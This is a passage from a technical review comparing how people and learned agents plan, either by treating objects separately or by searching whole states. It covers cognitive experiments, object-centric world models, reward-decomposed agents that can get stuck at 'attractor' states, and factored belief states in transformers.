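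The two accounts differ when, for example, routes to the left and right look equally good but an obstacle blocks the right one. The formula includes that obstacle, because a planner who left it out might go right and get stuck. The just-in-time model includes it only if the first imagined route happens to go right. On 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model included fewer objects on average than the formula.

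Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original maze experiments. The just-in-time model and the formula matched people's memory for obstacles almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The gap was wider for which obstacles people revealed with the mouse, a more direct record of planning as it happens. In the two experiments that measured this, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 for the just-in-time model, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the formula.

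In a second task, participants saw a ball suspended above an array of bumpers, predicted where it would land, and then answered questions about where the bumpers had been. With 220 participants, the just-in-time model again had a small lead, 0.87 to 0.82. Chen and colleagues then tested 50 more people on scenes for which the accounts make different predictions. Some bumpers were certain to deflect the ball but did not affect which of five bins it would land in. Others had only about an even chance of being in the ball's path, but changed the bin if they were. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with their memory, compared with −0.65 for the formula's.

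The position of the bumpers on the screen does not explain this. A further experiment with 100 people used pairs of scenes that looked almost identical, but swapped the entrance and exit of a teleporter, which changed the ball's path. People chose the right position for 69% of the objects that the ball would hit, but did no better than chance for the other objects.

People seem to build a partial model as they go, and its contents depend on the future they are currently imagining. Results from both of Chen and colleagues' tasks support the idea that people leave objects out of their models. However, the researchers point out that their scenes are static and have a single target object. The tasks therefore could not show how people handle several objects that all move.

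### Imagining one moving object at a time

Balaban and Ullman's *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) studied this in nine experiments with 313 people in total. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), some participants watched an animation of a bouncing ball, which then vanished, and judged when it would hit the ground. Others saw two balls bouncing at different rhythms before both vanished.

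Balaban and Ullman compared a parallel model, which moves both imagined balls at the same time, with a serial model, which moves only one at a time. Suppose one ball would land after 1 second and the other after 1.5 seconds. A parallel simulation that runs at normal speed gives the right answer for both. In the simplest serial version, the second ball doesn't start moving until the first has landed, so the answers are 1 second and 2.5 seconds.

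People were accurate with one ball, but the serial model fitted their answers best when there were two. Strong cues that the balls belonged together reduced the difficulty with two balls but didn't eliminate it. The difficulty persisted with very simple physics, and Balaban and Ullman also ruled out having to make two responses as the cause. Offering people money for correct answers did not seem to help, Ullman told the Harvard Gazette. People did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed, which fits with earlier research. People can typically track about four visible objects at once, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, so the limit of one seems to be specific to imagination.

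This clearly supports the idea that people simulate objects one at a time, but the participants were predicting events rather than choosing actions. An operator with this limit would find it laborious to compare complete futures in which three crates move at once. She could imagine the red crate's whole journey and then the blue crate's, but she would miss any collision between them unless she kept switching back and forth. That is a reason to plan for each crate separately, though it doesn't show that people do. The limit also matters less in tasks where only one thing moves at a time. In chess, a player can imagine moving one piece, leave the others where they are, and still evaluate the whole board.

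### Splitting a task into stages

People also break tasks into subgoals, which can reduce the amount of search. With three options at each step, a blind search for a ten-step route has to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. If the planner knows a good halfway point, two five-step searches cover only 3⁵ + 3⁵ = 486 sequences.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose subgoals to make such savings without lengthening the route too much. In their model, the score R(s, z) for planning from state s to subgoal z is minus the expected length of the route, minus the expected time that the search takes. The planner then chains subgoals together to get the best total:

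V(s) = max over z of [R(s, z) + V(z)]

The goal is always one of the options for z, and V is 0 there. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average V over all the trips a person might have to make.

Correa and colleagues tested this on 806 people and 30 networks of eight locations. Each participant learned a network by making trips through it. Locations appeared in random positions around a circle, so the distances between them on the screen gave no hint about the route. Participants then planned further trips and named a location they would visit along the way or use as a subgoal. Those who chose subgoals more often had tended to take shorter routes, although the correlation was modest (−0.29).

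The model matched people's choices better than two rival theories. One assumes that people divide a network so as to describe the best routes as briefly as possible, and the other that they look for clusters of closely connected locations. But a simple rule matched best. It favours the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes. Under one kind of search, this rule makes similar predictions to the model, so people may get most of the benefit without working out how much computation their planning needs. They could not have been choosing just the places they had visited most, because Correa and colleagues added short trips to make other locations equally familiar.

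Each subgoal in this experiment is a location, and the location is the entire state, so each stage is still a small search over whole states. For the crane, the equivalent subgoal would be a halfway arrangement of all three crates. The experiment is evidence that people divide plans into stages over time, but it doesn't test whether they divide them by object.

In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025), the subgoals were parts of a structure. Participants had to copy the silhouette of a tower with rectangular blocks that they could not move once placed. The screen highlighted one region of the tower at a time. People could plan for as long as they liked, but then had only four seconds to place each block. The 80 people analysed in the first study planned for about nine seconds on average.

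Binder and colleagues estimated each region's difficulty by running a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising position found so far. Regions that required more search generally took people longer to plan, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation was only 0.35 for a search that tried all shorter sequences before longer ones. Simple visual features, especially the number of holes, explained some of the remaining differences. So within each region, people's planning times are consistent with a search over arrangements of blocks, helped by shortcuts.

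Binder and colleagues also simulated three strategies for choosing regions on 500 towers. One compared complete sequences of regions and picked the one that took the least computation to plan. The other two chose regions as they went, scoring each by the share of the tower it completed minus a multiple of the computation needed to plan it. The strategy that considered only the next region reached a dead end on 68% of the towers, because the blocks it had placed made the rest impossible to build. Considering one further region reduced this to 17%. On the towers that all the strategies could solve, the search for block placements with this lookahead covered about nine positions, whereas a search without subgoals covered more than 1,300 on average across the towers. But the lookahead strategy also evaluated over 1,100 candidate regions, which moved much of the search from placing blocks to choosing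 regions.

When people chose between two regions of the same size, they considered how much planning each would take. Their choices were also consistent with considering how hard the rest of the tower would be. This is closer to planning by parts than the network experiment is, since a person can fill a region without deciding where every other block goes. But the experimenters drew the regions, and a person who considers what each region leaves to be built is not treating the regions as separate problems.

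### Working on one car at a time

The closest evidence for per-object planning comes from Rush Hour, a puzzle in which cars and lorries on a 6-by-6 board can only slide forwards or backwards, and the player has to get the red car out through the right-hand side. Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, suggested that people start with the red car and work backwards. If car 1 blocks the red car, the next subgoal is to move car 1. It may be free to move in one direction, while moving it in the other requires moving cars 2 and 3 first.

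These chains of reasoning form a tree. Any one of several moves can achieve a subgoal, but a move that isn't yet available may require several subgoals. In the model, a person works down the tree from the red car, choosing at random among the options at each branch. At every subgoal, the person also has a small chance of giving up and making a random move. This chance is the model's only adjustable number, and it averaged 7% across people. At that rate, a person would get through a chain of five subgoals without giving up about 70% of the time.

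Olieslagers and colleagues gave 42 people 70 puzzles, each with nine cars, and recorded 46,965 board positions. Between 80% and 90% of people's moves were in the tree, although the tree contained a much smaller share of the available moves. People preferred moves that needed only a short chain of reasoning. They also sometimes moved a car and then immediately moved it back, especially when far from a solution. The model reproduces this behavior, which an optimal planner would never show.

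The alternative model made random moves until the solution was within a certain distance, then nearly optimal ones. It predicted people's moves much less accurately, but it was a weak baseline. Olieslagers and colleagues did not compare their model with a search over whole boards guided by a sensible scoring rule, so the result supports the idea that people think about particular cars but doesn't rule out whole-board search as an explanation for the same moves.

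Even if the model is right, people do not plan for each car independently. The red car's goal creates a subgoal for car 1, which may create others for cars 2 and 3, and the layout of the whole board determines these connections. People may plan one object at a time while tracking how the objects affect each other, in which case much of the intelligence is in choosing which object to consider next.

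### Searching over whole positions

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large body of work that treats human planning as tree search, the exploration of branching sequences of actions. The possible sequences multiply as quickly for people as for the crane program, so much of this research studies how people avoid searching most of them. In one task, people could earn large rewards only by accepting large losses first. They looked several steps ahead, but often stopped exploring branches that began with a large loss.

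One of the strongest examples is a version of noughts and crosses that van Opheusden and colleagues used in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players place tokens on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is not yet over. The paper's model of a human player scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as partly completed rows, and adding up their weights. It then runs a best-first search, extending the line of play that currently scores best for both sides. It discards low-scoring moves and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the score.

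The model predicts individual players' moves well. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that when the model is fit to players of different strengths, experts search more deeply and overlook fewer patterns. The model judges positions in a factored way, by adding up small terms like the approximate values for the ring of computers, but its search is unified because it runs over whole boards. These results do not conflict with the maze experiments, since people who overlook patterns are also leaving things out.

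Evidence from chess is more mixed. An analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players, especially better ones, thought longer in positions where a deep search would improve their choice of move. Time pressure and counting backwards, which interfere with search, have also hurt experts' play more than novices'. But other experiments found no difference in search between experts and novices. In a 1973 study, experienced players were better at reconstructing legal positions than scrambled ones, which suggests that they remember familiar groups of pieces, larger than a single object but smaller than a whole position. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess.

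Brain recordings also give some support for step-by-step search. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in the cells that normally track its position sweeps ahead along the possible paths, and these sweeps tend to match the path it then takes. In people, researchers have found a slow form of simulation that takes roughly 800 milliseconds per state. But in a maze, as in the network experiment, a state is a single location, so we can't tell from the sweeps whether the animal would treat several objects jointly.

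The popularity of tree search is weaker evidence than it may appear. Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they mostly fit models to people's choices, and they can only favour a model they have tried. As Kuperwajs and colleagues note, most earlier studies assumed that people have a complete and fixed representation of the task. Interpretations can be uncertain even in the standard laboratory task, which involves just two choices in a row. Some researchers argue that apparent planning there could come from a sophisticated form of habit learning, and others that apparent habit could come from planning with a mistaken model.

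The tasks also differ in how strongly their parts are coupled. In four-in-a-row, one token can extend several rows and block several others, so planning for each token separately would make little sense. In Rush Hour, the goal concerns one car, and most of the others matter only if they are in the way. People could reasonably search whole positions in the first game and follow individual cars in the second. To test this properly, researchers would have to vary the coupling within a single task and fit both kinds of model to the same moves.

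### From people to learned agents

Some of these findings reflect human limits that a trained network might not have. People seem able to imagine only one object moving at a time, but a network can update the positions of many objects in a single layer. It may therefore gain little from simulating them one by one, and have less need to avoid comparing complete futures.

Whether leaving things out helps also depends on the planner's resources. Chen and colleagues compared strategies while varying the penalties for using computation and memory. The just-in-time model was best under most combinations. But when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory, including every object from the start was better, probably because the just-in-time model has to plan again each time it finds a new obstacle. A network that can store many objects but has a fixed amount of computation per decision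 could well be in that position.

Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the planner searches. In a simple grid, Correa and colleagues found that a halfway point reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a planner that moved at random until it reached the goal. Human preferences for subgoals therefore apply only to agents that search in a similar way.

The laboratory tasks are another limitation, because most take minutes to learn, involve a handful of objects and give people little reason to care about the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in familiar surroundings may rely on what they already know about which details matter, such as the useful landmarks in their home town. A network trained on millions of examples of one task is more like a person in familiar surroundings than a participant seeing a maze for the first time. It might select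 the relevant objects in one step, with no visible process of adding them.

A network trained on human behaviour could learn human methods, but imitation alone would not prove that it had. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe Maia, a chess program trained on games between people, which captures how players at different levels choose their moves. As with the two crane programs, different internal processes can produce the same moves.

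Any planner that considers sequences of actions one by one faces pressure to reduce search. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks trained to find their way through graphs developed preferences for subgoals similar to people's, which suggests that these preferences do not depend on the limits of human memory. But a subgoal in a graph is a place to pass through, so the similarity concerns how people and networks divide a route into stages. A network could divide routes this way while still representing each place as a single whole.

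## What happens when agents are built to treat objects separately?

The experiments on people can't show whether dividing a problem by object is a good method or just a way to cope with a limited imagination. Engineers can test this more directly by building an agent whose world model keeps objects separate and comparing it with one whose model doesn't. Keeping objects separate often speeds up learning, though not on every task. Engineers have also built agents that divide the decision itself, with a separate learner for each source of reward. Such an agent can stand still within reach of several rewards and collect none of them.

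### Turning an image into objects

Suppose the crane program's only input is a camera image of the floor. An ordinary neural network would compress the image into one list of numbers, called a latent vector, with no part set aside for the red crate. An object-centric world model instead produces a set of vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object. Many systems find the slots with a method called slot attention, in which the slots compete for small patches of the image, each slot is updated to fit the patches it gets, and the process repeats a few times. In the simplest version, the network is trained to rebuild the image from its slots, so nobody has to label the crates.

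In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) use one slot for each object that might appear and one for the background, so the crane program would need four slots. The slots have no fixed order, so the red crate could be in slot 1 for one image and slot 3 for the next. To keep track of it, their system can start the slots for each new image from those of the previous one.

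The world model then has to predict every slot's next state. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, divide this prediction into what an object does by itself and what other objects do to it. Leaving out random noise, the formula is

next state of i = f_self(i, action) + sum over j of f_inter(i, j)

where the sum covers only the objects j that are interacting with object i at that moment. Suppose the red crate is in column 4 and the crane pushes it one square east. The first function predicts column 5. If the blue crate is blocking the way, the second function contributes −1 and red stays in column 4. If blue is somewhere else, it does not enter the calculation. The same two functions apply to every crate, so anything the model learns from red and blue also helps it predict green.

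Feng and colleagues also separate each object's fixed properties, such as colour and mass, from those that change, such as position and speed. An interaction can depend on both but can alter only the second kind.

The survey *World Models* (2026) points out two limits of models that treat objects separately. If the model considers every possible interaction between pairs of objects, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The approach also assumes that a scene divides cleanly into objects, but some scenes, such as a heap of sand, do not.

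Another way to find the parts is to look at what actions change. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Flipping the power switch and doing nothing lead to different results only in whether the lamp is on, which reveals power as a separate factor. Their method, ACF (action-controllable factorization), makes the same comparison with images. For the crane, it would compare how likely a given next situation is after "move red east" and after "wait":

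P(next situation | move red east) / P(next situation | wait) = P(red's next position | move red east) / P(red's next position | wait)

The terms for blue and green are the same in both probabilities, so they cancel, and the ratio depends only on red's next position. ACF trains classifiers to recognise the effects of each action. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that each classifier comes to rely on a different part of the representation, because it must detect what is distinctive about its own action. They also prove that the parts of the learned representation match the true controllable factors, apart from their order and scale, if the effects of actions are sparse enough in that representation and some further conditions hold.

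They tested ACF on images from three standard grid worlds (Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey). It separated the factors better than three other methods. In Taxi, planning with the learned factors worked nearly as well as planning with factors that an expert had specified. The method needs an action that does nothing, and it is not designed to find factors that the agent can't control. A factor also need not be a whole object, since the lamp is one object with two factors. ACF gives an agent a factored state and a factored transition model, but a planner could still use both to search over whole states.

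### Comparisons with single-vector models

Researchers usually compare object-centric systems with DreamerV3, which represents the whole situation in one latent state and trains its policy on futures that its world model generates. Whether the object-centric system performs better depends on the task and on other differences between the two systems.

Vakhitov and colleagues tested their system, COMET, on eight tasks from four collections. The tasks include reaching for an object among distractors, lifting a block with a robot arm and defending a position in a shooting game. Early in training, COMET had a higher average score than both systems with a single latent state and other object-centric systems. This is evidence that COMET learns faster on average, but it doesn't establish whether the single-state systems catch up later or do better on particular tasks.

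Vakhitov and colleagues also tried a transition model for COMET that predicted all the slots from a single vector representing the action. The results were poor because everything about every object had to pass through that vector. The final version combines the action with each slot separately, and the slots then exchange information before the model predicts the next state.

Feng and colleagues tested their model on simulated robots and compared it with two single-latent world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and with EIT, an object-centric learner that has no world model. The table shows success rates with combinations of object properties that did not appear in training.

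| Task | Feng and colleagues | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks and flipping switches | 91% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Household tasks in iGibson | 79% | 70% | 65% | 62% |
| Household and tabletop tasks in Libero | 76% | 73% | 69% | 59% |

The unstructured TD-MPC2 did best on the first task, where all four systems succeeded at least 90% of the time. The object-centric model did best on the other two, but the reported uncertainties there are mostly between 12 and 18 percentage points, so its small lead over EIT in Libero is weak evidence that it performs better.

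Part of the object-centric model's advantage over DreamerV3 may come from its image features rather than from treating objects separately. Feng and colleagues took those features from a large network that had already trained on other pictures. They also compared their model with DINO-WM, which uses similar features but doesn't divide the scene into objects. In a simulated kitchen, the error in predicted images was 0.102 for DreamerV3, 0.038 for the object-centric model and 0.035 for DINO-WM, so the pretrained features could account for the whole improvement in prediction there. DINO-WM did slightly worse than the object-centric model in two other environments, and it also had lower success rates when both learned from recorded data.

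Feng and colleagues then removed parts of their system one at a time. In Libero, the full system succeeded on 81% of attempts at single tasks, compared with 77% without the separation between fixed and changing properties. When the model treated every object as always interacting with every other, the figure fell to 63%. The largest fall, to 58%, came from removing the two-level policy, which first chooses an interaction to bring about and then works out the movements. Splitting decisions into two levels therefore mattered more than separating each object's fixed and changing properties.

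*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) compares an object-centric model, DLPWM, with DreamerV3, a single-vector model. Both were trained on recordings of a robot arm lifting blocks. They predicted future images about equally well, and DLPWM was generally better at reconstructing the current image, even for combinations of shape and colour that were missing from the training data. But policies that used DLPWM performed clearly worse than those that used DreamerV3. The DLPWM policies learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps and then struggled to grasp and lift it.

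To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments at which the arm touched an object. The vector for the object should have stayed the same until contact, but it began to change up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was close. They suspect that these early changes corrupted the information the policy relied on just when it had to be precise. This remains a hypothesis, and the comparison used only two training runs per system. Still, it is plausible that an object-centric model has the most trouble keeping objects apart when they interact, and in manipulation tasks those interactions determine the reward.

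GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, avoided the problem of perception by giving the agent a list of items and their attributes, such as a potion that is "in inventory". They also gave it ready-made skills, each meant to change one item's attribute. Their model, MEAD, only predicts whether a proposed change will succeed. If it does, that item changes, and if not, the model assumes nothing changes. With five items and three possible attributes each, MEAD has 15 possible changes to evaluate, compared with 243 possible next states.

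GX-Chen and colleagues tested MEAD on crafting games and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon games where the agent has to find and use items. MEAD needed about a tenth as much experience as DreamerV3, while PPO, a standard method with no world model, needed roughly a hundred times as much as DreamerV3. All three received the same list of items and the same skills, so a factored state alone can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to giving the world model a narrower prediction task, which exploits the fact that a skill normally changes one item at a time.

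MEAD's knowledge also carried over better to new tasks. The agents first spent 200,000 frames in a practice environment with many kinds of item and no task. MEAD then learned the real tasks faster, while DreamerV3 earned no meaningful reward in the time allowed. In further experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues showed that an agent can learn both the skills and the mapping from observations to items, though learning the mapping required labelled examples.

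### Planning with a set of objects

Most of these systems still plan over whole states. COMET, for example, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. Each point in the tree is a complete set of slots. For each candidate action, COMET predicts the next state of all the slots together and estimates a single value for the result.

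COMET gives some objects more weight than others. It calculates a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each slot, and the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values attend less to slots with low scores. This resembles how people leave irrelevant obstacles out of their plans. The network still evaluates the remaining objects together.

*Slot-MPC* (2026) also plans with slots by reducing the distance between the slots it predicts and those that describe the goal. Its world model learns from recorded data with no rewards, so the system uses the goal only when planning.

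MEAD switches between two joint planners. While exploring, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to find situations it has rarely visited. Once it has a goal, it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. Each point in the network is a complete list of items and attributes, and each link has length −log p, where p is the predicted chance that the change will succeed. The shortest path is therefore the sequence of changes most likely to work. For instance, two changes with a 90% chance each have an 81% chance of both succeeding, so they make a better route than one change with a 50% chance.

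An earlier robot system defines its goal as a sum of one term per object, but its planner evaluates the outcome for all the objects together. In *Factored World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Biza, Kipf and colleagues (2022) taught a simulated arm to build structures from up to eight blocks. At each step, the system considers 10,000 places to pick up or put down a block and, for each, predicts where every block would end up. A block almost in its goal position adds its remaining distance to the score, a block in the gripper adds 1, and any other block adds 2. The system takes the action with the lowest total.

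Suppose one block is in place, one is in the gripper and one is on the table, so the total is about 3. Placing the second block correctly would reduce the total to 2. If the same movement also knocked the first block out of place, the total would be 4, and the system would look for a better action. A planner that considered only the second block would miss the effect on the first. With an ensemble of 20 models, the system succeeded around 70% of the time on structures it had not seen in training, which took up to 12 actions to build. On a physical robot, without further training, it succeeded around 40% of the time. The system received a separate image of each block, so it didn't have to find the objects itself.

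The two-level policy in Feng and colleagues' system comes closer to planning by parts. To put a kettle on the stove, the upper level first selects an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. The lower level works out the movements for each. The upper level uses the whole state, but it considers only one or two objects at a time as starting points for a new interaction. Without this restriction it would have too many options, because ten objects form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of interaction.

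Chang, Dayan and colleagues built a system that plans for each object separately (*Hierarchical Abstraction for Combinatorial Generalization in Object Rearrangement*, 2022). It takes images of the current scene and the goal, extracts slots from both, and matches the slots that describe the same object. It then selects the object whose state differs most from its goal, looks up an action that moves an object from the current location to the goal location, and repeats the process with a new image.

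The system learns these actions from recordings in which one object moves at a time. It separates each slot into the object's identity and its state, then groups similar states to form a graph. Each point in the graph is a location for a single object, and each link is an action that has moved some object between two locations. This graph is far smaller than one whose points are arrangements of all the objects, and it lets the system move a blue crate along a path it has only seen a red crate take.

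Chang and colleagues trained the system on scenes with four objects and tested it with four to seven. The score is the share of initially unmet goals it achieved. In a simple task of moving blocks to new positions, it scored 0.94 with four blocks and 0.89 with seven. An otherwise similar version that used a graph of complete arrangements scored 0.07 with four blocks, about the same as taking random actions would. It often had nothing to look up because most of the test arrangements would have been missing from its graph.

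When the blocks had to be stacked, the per-object system scored 0.58 with four blocks and 0.24 with seven. Stacking has the kind of coupling that caused the Sussman anomaly, because the lower blocks have to be in place first. The system needed a more elaborate procedure to choose which block to move. But coupling may not fully explain the drop, because the score also fell in a second rearrangement task with more varied objects, from 0.64 with four objects to 0.41 with seven.

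These results show that per-object planning can work well when objects move independently, but not that it beats a good joint planner. Chang and colleagues tested a planner that searched over predictions for all the slots. It scored 0.16 on the simple task with four blocks and took 11 hours to run instead of 20 minutes. However, they report that its predictions were poor, so an accurate world model might have made it much more competitive.

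### Separate learners with one set of actions

An agent can also divide its decisions without having a world model. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made up of several subagents, each of which learns a value for every action based on its own reward function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

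Adding up values can work better than asking each subagent to recommend an action. Suppose one subagent values three actions at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. If each recommended only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator would choose the first or third, each worth 10 in total. If the arbitrator added the values instead, it would choose the second, which is worth 18.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to neural networks. The designer divides the reward into several parts, and the network has a separate output, or head, for each one. Each head produces a value for every action, and the agent again takes the action with the highest total.

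In the first test, the agent collects fruit on a 10-by-10 grid. Fruit can appear in ten locations, five of which contain fruit at the start of each game, and the network has one head per location. For an agent that ignores the other fruit, the value of one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there. That makes at most 200 cases per head, or 2,000 for all ten, compared with about 60,000 combinations of the agent's position and the full set of remaining fruit.

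Van Seijen and colleagues compared their hybrid method with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, using the same network for both. DQN trained the network on the error in the total value, while the hybrid method trained each head on its own error. The hybrid method did clearly better. Restricting each head's input to the agent's position and the state of that head's fruit improved the hybrid method further but made DQN worse.

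The hybrid method also achieved above-human scores in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which has over 150 objects. The designers helped by extracting the objects' positions from the screen and deciding how to divide up the reward.

### Three goals and an agent that never moves

In the hybrid method's basic form, each head learns its values from the formula

value of an action = own reward + discount × highest own value available at the next step

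The problem is the last term, which assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that head, although the arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total across all heads. The separate planners for the two broken machines made the same mistake about their shared repairer.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that treating objects separately can go badly wrong. Its example has three fruits in different directions, all equally far from the agent. Suppose, similarly, that an agent stands at a junction of three corridors, each with a goal at its end worth the same reward. The agent can wait or step into one of the corridors. The discount factor is 0.9, and a separate module calculates the value of each goal.

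Each module assumes that the agent will go straight to that module's goal after the current step. Suppose a goal has a value of 1 if the agent waits for one step first. A step towards the goal leaves the agent one step nearer than waiting would, so the goal's value is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A step into a different corridor leaves the agent one step further away than waiting would, so the goal's value is 0.9.

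| Action | Value for goal A | Value for goal B | Value for goal C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step towards A | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.91 |

Steps towards B and C also score 2.91, so the agent waits. The situation is the same at the next step, so it never moves, even though each of its modules, acting alone, would send it down a corridor.

The true values are lower. If each goal is two steps from the junction, the best plan reaches the first goal on the second move. The agent then has to walk back to the junction after each goal, so it reaches the second goal on the sixth move and the third on the tenth. In the same units, this plan is worth 1.11 + 0.73 + 0.48 = 2.32. If the agent waits for one step first, the plan is worth 0.9 × 2.32, or about 2.09. The modules overestimate both options, but they overestimate waiting by more (0.91 compared with 0.59), because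 entering a corridor lowers the values from the modules for the other two goals, while waiting doesn't require any module's value to fall.

The general reason is that a sum of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of a sum, and larger whenever the modules favour different actions. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if this overestimate makes staying there look better than any available action. Adding randomness to the choice of action would not solve the problem, because waiting looks strictly better than the alternatives.

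Whether the agent gets stuck also depends on its discount factor, γ. Waiting scores 3 and moving scores 1/γ + 2γ, so the agent gets stuck if γ is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.4, moving scores 3.3, so the agent moves. Laroche and colleagues proved a more general result. If the agent can undo every action and no reward is negative, no state is an attractor as long as γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For an agent that can move in four directions, that limit is one third.

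The crane program would not get stuck this way, because moving the red crate towards its bay does not move the others further from theirs. If the crates are 2, 5 and 9 squares from their bays, the three separate values add up to −19 for waiting and −18 for moving any one crate a square closer. But because the total is the same whichever crate moves, the program would still need the rule "nearest crate first" to choose between them.

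### Learning the value of what the agent really does

The standard fix is to have each module, or head, learn the value of its goal under the policy that the whole agent follows. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this approach with the original hybrid method, in which each head's update uses the next action that is best for that head. In the corrected version, every head uses the next action with the highest total value across all the heads, so the heads still learn separate values, but for the same policy.

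This removes the overestimate because, once the policy is fixed, the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards from A, B and C. In the three corridors, if the agent always waited, no module would receive a reward, so waiting forever would be worth nothing. Once the agent had learned the best plan, the modules' values for their goals would be 1.11, 0.73 and 0.48, depending on their place in the order, and the total would be correct.

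Russell and Zimdars made the same point by comparing two learning algorithms. In Q-learning, each subagent learns as if the action best for itself will come next, while in Sarsa it learns from the action the agent actually takes. The agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy if every subagent uses Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they all use Q-learning.

Another option is to calculate each module's values as if all future actions will be random. The modules' values then rest on the same assumption about the future, even though it is wrong, and there are no attractors. Van Seijen and colleagues found that this worked better for their hybrid method in the fruit task than calculating each head's values as if the agent would take that head's best action. The drawback is that the agent becomes too cautious. Laroche and colleagues point out that it would avoid crossing a bridge, because someone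 walking at random on a bridge would probably fall off.

Laroche and colleagues compared these approaches in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. The agent gains 1 point for each fruit it eats and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, but each fruit's module receives only the agent's position and whether its own fruit is still there.

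With a discount factor of 0.9, modules that assumed the agent would take their own best action led it to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. It scored only slightly higher than a simple baseline. Modules that assumed random actions did better but rarely collected all the fruit, because the agent stayed too far from the ghosts. Modules that predicted the arbitrator's choices were close to optimal, although they had some difficulty with the last few fruits.

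Modules that assumed their own best action also came close to optimal once Laroche and colleagues reduced the discount factor to 0.4. They learned slightly faster than the repaired version. Going for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game, so an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards can still do well. But at that discount factor, a fruit ten steps away is worth only 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, it hid values this small, so the agent could respond only to nearby fruit. The repaired version did better even with noise of 100 times the variance.

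Separate values that assume too much can still have an advantage because they are easier to learn. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues calculated the exact values for a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits and trained networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. The networks that learned the separate values made better decisions because they reproduced their targets more accurately, even though in theory the true values lead to better decisions than the sum of the separate values. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became common.

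The repair has a drawback too. Laroche and colleagues proved that it leads to the best possible policy if every module receives the full state. In Pac-Boy, each module receives only a small part of it and has to estimate what the arbitrator will do, since that depends on the other fruits. Learning is therefore not guaranteed to converge, although it always did in their experiments. To get exact values, a module for one fruit would need information about all 75, and its problem would no longer be small and separate.

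## Does training lead networks to factor the world unprompted?

Object-centric agents represent objects separately because engineers designed them to. Most large networks, usually transformers, have no slots reserved for individual objects. A transformer learns to predict the next symbol, or token, in a sequence. In experiments, small transformers nevertheless learned to keep separate estimates for separate hidden processes. But other networks perform well with disorganised or inaccurate internal models, so ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will represent separate things separately.

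### Beliefs that stay separate

A network that predicts a sequence usually can't see the process that produces it. At best it can have a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose a red crate and a blue crate are hidden in a warehouse, each in the left or right half, and all four arrangements are equally likely. Each crate has its own sensor, which reports the correct half 90% of the time. An observer receives only a code, A, B, C or D, that identifies the pair of readings. Code A means that both sensors read "left".

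After code A, the observer should be 90% sure that red is on the left and 90% sure that blue is too. The chance that both are on the left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and multiplication gives the chances of the other arrangements too. The observer can therefore store two separate beliefs without losing information, even though the code is a single letter.

Shai and colleagues call the parts of such a process conditionally independent, which means that each token updates the belief about each part separately. If b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about two parts, and T₁ and T₂ are the updates that a token calls for, then

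(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = b₁T₁ ⊗ b₂T₂

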